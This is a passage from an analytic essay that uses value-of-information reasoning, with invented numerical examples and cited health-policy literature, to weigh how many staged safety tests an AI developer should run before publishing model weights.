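The gains shrink because each stage prevents half as much harm as the one before, while the loss from false warnings stays at about 4 points. If the developer acted on a warning in the fourth stage, it would avoid 3.75 points of harm but give up 3.86 points of benefit.

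The probabilities lead to the same answer. After three clean results, the probability of danger is about 1.6%. A warning in the fourth stage would raise it to about 13.9%, still below the decision threshold of 14.3%. The developer should therefore publish whatever the result, so the fourth stage is worthless even if it is free and takes no time.

The one small exception is a developer that keeps testing after an early warning. One warning and three clean results leave the danger at 13.9% in any order, so the developer might eventually have reason to publish. A fourth stage would then add about 0.3 points. The developer would have to count the warning along with the clean results, rather than repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

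### Adding the delay

Suppose each stage takes six weeks, or about 1.5 months. The next table multiplies each value by the fraction of the release's effects that remains after the delay. In one version, these effects fade by 10% a month. In the other, they stay constant until a rival publishes a comparable model, which happens after four months on average.

| Stages | Delay in months | Effect left after fading | Value with fading | Chance that no rival has published | Value with a rival |
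|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 30.0 | 100% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 85.4% | 47.4 | 68.7% | 38.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 72.9% | 48.3 | 47.2% | 31.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 62.2% | 43.4 | 32.5% | 22.6 |

With gradual fading, two stages are best, but they beat one by less than a point. With the rival, one stage is best, and adding a second would lose nearly 7 points. The second stage's 10.7-point gain has to make up for delaying the 55.5 points that the developer could expect after the first.

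A developer can decide after each stage whether to add another. In medicine, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends that researchers stop recruiting when the expected value of the next group's results falls below the cost per patient. The lower-risk developer can apply a similar rule to its current estimate of danger. With gradual fading, another six-week stage is worthwhile if that estimate is above about 5.2%. One clean result lowers the estimate from 10% to 5.5%, and a second lowers it to 3.0%, so the developer publishes after two stages. With the rival, the threshold is about 8.1%, so the developer publishes after one.

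This limit is the same at every stage only because every stage is equally informative. In the technology-adoption rule from *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy*, the limits for adopting and rejecting converge as the firm's uncertainty falls, until more information is no longer worth its cost.

Slow results can remove the case for testing altogether. Thijssen and Bregantini (2017), in *Costly Sequential Experimentation and Project Valuation*, model a decision maker who pays for noisy evidence about whether a new technology is good or bad. In their model, the range of beliefs that justifies more testing shrinks as results take longer to arrive. In some cases it disappears, and it is best to decide immediately whatever one believes. In the invented example, the stage adds most when the risk is exactly at the decision threshold, where it adds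 38.6 points if the results are immediate and 10.9 if they take a year. A year-long stage that cost more than 10.9 points to run would therefore never be worthwhile.

Thijssen and Bregantini also find that noisier evidence narrows the range, since a developer learns less from each week of noisy testing. In Dixit and Pindyck's investment rule, by contrast, greater volatility is a reason to wait, because an investor has more to learn by waiting when the price is volatile.

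The developer can avoid much of the delay by running tests at the same time. Two independent tests that both finish within six weeks would be worth about 56.5 points with gradual fading, compared with 48.3 if the developer ran them one after the other. Three tests run at the same time would be worth 59.5. The developer should run stages in sequence only when it needs the result of one to begin the next safely, for example when specialists must test a model before the public can use it on the developer's servers.

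### When one stage is too few

A later stage can add more than an earlier one. In the higher-risk case, where the chance of danger is 20%, the first stage is worth 16 points before counting delay, the second adds 26.2 and the third adds 11.4. Much of the evidence from the first stage is needed just to make release barely acceptable, and the second stage builds on that. With six-week stages, this developer should plan on three stages with gradual fading, worth 33.4 points after counting delay, or two with the rival, worth 19.9.

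If the probability of danger starts at 30%, a single stage has no value, because a clean result lowers it only to 18.4%. But two clean results lower it to 10.6%, and a plan of two stages is worth about 18 points before accounting for delay. A cautious developer that judged each stage separately would never start the first one. It should compare whole plans instead, and abandon its plan if it sees a warning.

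### Stages that miss the same dangers

All these figures assume independent stages, but real stages often share their weaknesses, for example because the same staff write the tests.

Suppose 40% of dangerous models have a danger that no stage can reveal, and a stage produces a warning for five sixths of the others. The first stage still has 50% power, so it is still worth 25.5 points before delay. However, four fifths of the dangerous models that pass it have a hidden danger, so a second stage would produce a warning for only one in six of the dangerous models that the first one missed. The second stage's gain falls from 10.7 points to 0.7, far too little to justify another six weeks.

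A third stage would be worthless. A dangerous model that had passed two stages would have a 3.3% chance of producing a warning, compared with 5% for a safe one, so a warning would slightly lower the probability that the model is dangerous.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that when sources of information tend to make the same errors, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. Even a great many such sources may be worth considerably less than perfect information. In the example with hidden dangers, no number of stages could add more than 36 points, whereas perfect information would add 60.

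For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much shared error costs. If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of every pair have a correlation of c, together they are as precise as this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

With a correlation of 0.3 between them, four estimates are as good as about 2.1 independent ones. Adding more correlated estimates could never match four independent ones, because the equivalent number of independent estimates never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

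Some uncertainty also concerns things a test doesn't measure. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* points out that perfect knowledge of a chemical's toxicity would still leave people unsure how much of it the public will encounter. Similarly, a developer could learn exactly what its model can do without learning how many people would misuse it.

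How much the stages differ in method therefore matters more than how many there are, and a developer that wants a second stage should make it as different as possible from the first. If the public has already used the model on the developer's servers, having specialists retrain it for dangerous tasks will probably reveal more than another month of public use.

### The comparison with medical trials

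Health authorities face a similar choice when a new treatment looks better than the old one but the evidence is uncertain. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) compares three options: adopting the treatment without another trial, delaying adoption while a trial runs, or adopting it and running the trial at the same time.

If adoption is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one when the expected value of the trial's results exceeds the expected losses from running it. Those losses include the benefit that patients miss by not getting the new treatment during the trial. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives a hypothetical example in which research takes two years. The results would improve decisions for 5,000 later patients and save 435.5 years of good health. Patients would lose 127.4 years of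 good health because of the delay, leaving a net gain of 308.1 years.

The calculation of a trial's value has to exclude patients treated before the results arrive. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) shows that counting the time for recruitment, follow-up and analysis makes trials less likely to be worthwhile, and makes smaller trials better when a trial is still worthwhile. A developer should likewise schedule time to analyse the results, because analysis delays the release just as collecting them does.

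If an authority can reverse its decision, adopting the treatment during the trial may be the best of the three options, because patients benefit immediately. But in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, Eckermann and Willan find that the costs of reversal make the trial less valuable, because the authority will reverse its decision less often and gain less when it does. They argue that an authority can therefore find its best strategy by comparing the options, taking into account both the cost of reversal and the losses from delay.

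For a developer, the third option would mean publishing the weights, running the stage and withdrawing the model after a warning. Suppose the 10% monthly fade consists of benefits and harms the public would have experienced during the wait. If the lower-risk developer could recall every copy, publishing during a six-week stage would be worth about 51.8 points, compared with 47.4 for waiting for the result and 30 for publishing permanently.

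A developer can't recall every copy of a published model. Publishing first is better than waiting only if the copies that survive a withdrawal keep less than about a fifth of the model's remaining effect. Deleting the files from public platforms would mostly stop casual users, so it would probably remove more of the benefit than of the harm.

Publishing the weights therefore removes most of the third option. To preserve that option, the developer has to keep the weights private and offer hosted access during the stage.

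### When the inputs are guesses

Someone could object that these comparisons are only as reliable as their inputs, which are guesses. Calculating a plan's value to a tenth of a point may suggest more precision than those guesses support.

Regulators have the same problem when they can't quantify a benefit, and Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes break-even analysis as one way to deal with it. To use this method, the developer changes one input until its decision flips, then considers whether the true value could plausibly lie beyond that point. This is often easier than estimating the value itself.

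The next table does this for the first and second six-week stages in the lower-risk case, changing one input at a time. When it varies the second stage's inputs, it keeps the first stage's power at 50%.

| Input | Assumed value | The first stage is not worth its delay if the input is | The second stage is not worth its delay if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fade | 10% | above 34% | above 11.1% |
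| Length of the stage | 1.5 months | above 5.8 months | above 1.7 months |
| Power of the stage | 50% | below 16% | below 46% |
| Loss from a dangerous release | 600 points | below 297 points | below 564 points |
| Average time until a rival publishes (instead of the fade) | 4 months | below 2.4 months | below 8.5 months |

With gradual fading, the first stage remains worthwhile even if any one guess is wrong by a factor of about two. The second stage is more sensitive to errors: if its power were 45% instead of 50%, the developer would do better to publish after the first stage.

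Several guesses can also be wrong together. Landolt and colleagues address some of their uncertainty by choosing assumptions that count against their conclusion. For example, the defenders in their game can see exactly how far attackers have progressed, which overstates the defenders' strength. A developer can similarly test its plan with unfavourable figures. If the monthly fade were 20% and the power only 30%, the first stage would still be worth about 31 points, just above the 30 from immediate release. If the loss were also only 450 points, the stage would be worth 38.6 points and immediate release 45, so the developer should publish at once.

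Trying many combinations still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the ranges. In Commey's widest set of ranges, immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 33.4% of combinations and controlled access in 32.3%, a difference too small to give much reason to prefer either.

When the developer is worried about fraud, break-even analysis can show that the first stage is worthwhile without a precise estimate of how many frauds it would detect. In the earlier example of a dangerous model that causes 600 small frauds, the developer expects to detect 2.4 of them during the stage, which gives a power of 91%. Even if the 2.4 is ten times too high, the power is still 21%, above the 16% at which a six-week stage breaks even.

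The answer is less clear for intrusions into company networks. Suppose the developer expects a dangerous model to cause between 0.2 and 2 intrusions during the stage, and expects to hear about between 5% and 60% of them. The stage's power could then be anywhere from 1% to 70%. The break-even point of 16% is well inside that range, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to run the stage.

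In that case, the developer should first find out which of its guesses it can easily improve. For example, running harmless imitations of intrusions would help it estimate the share of real ones it would hear about. If that share is less than 8%, the stage would fall short of 16% power even with two intrusions. Six weeks of watching for intrusions would then not be worth the delay, but a direct test of the model's hacking ability might be. If the share is 60%, the value of the stage would still depend on how many intrusions to expect, which the imitations can't show.
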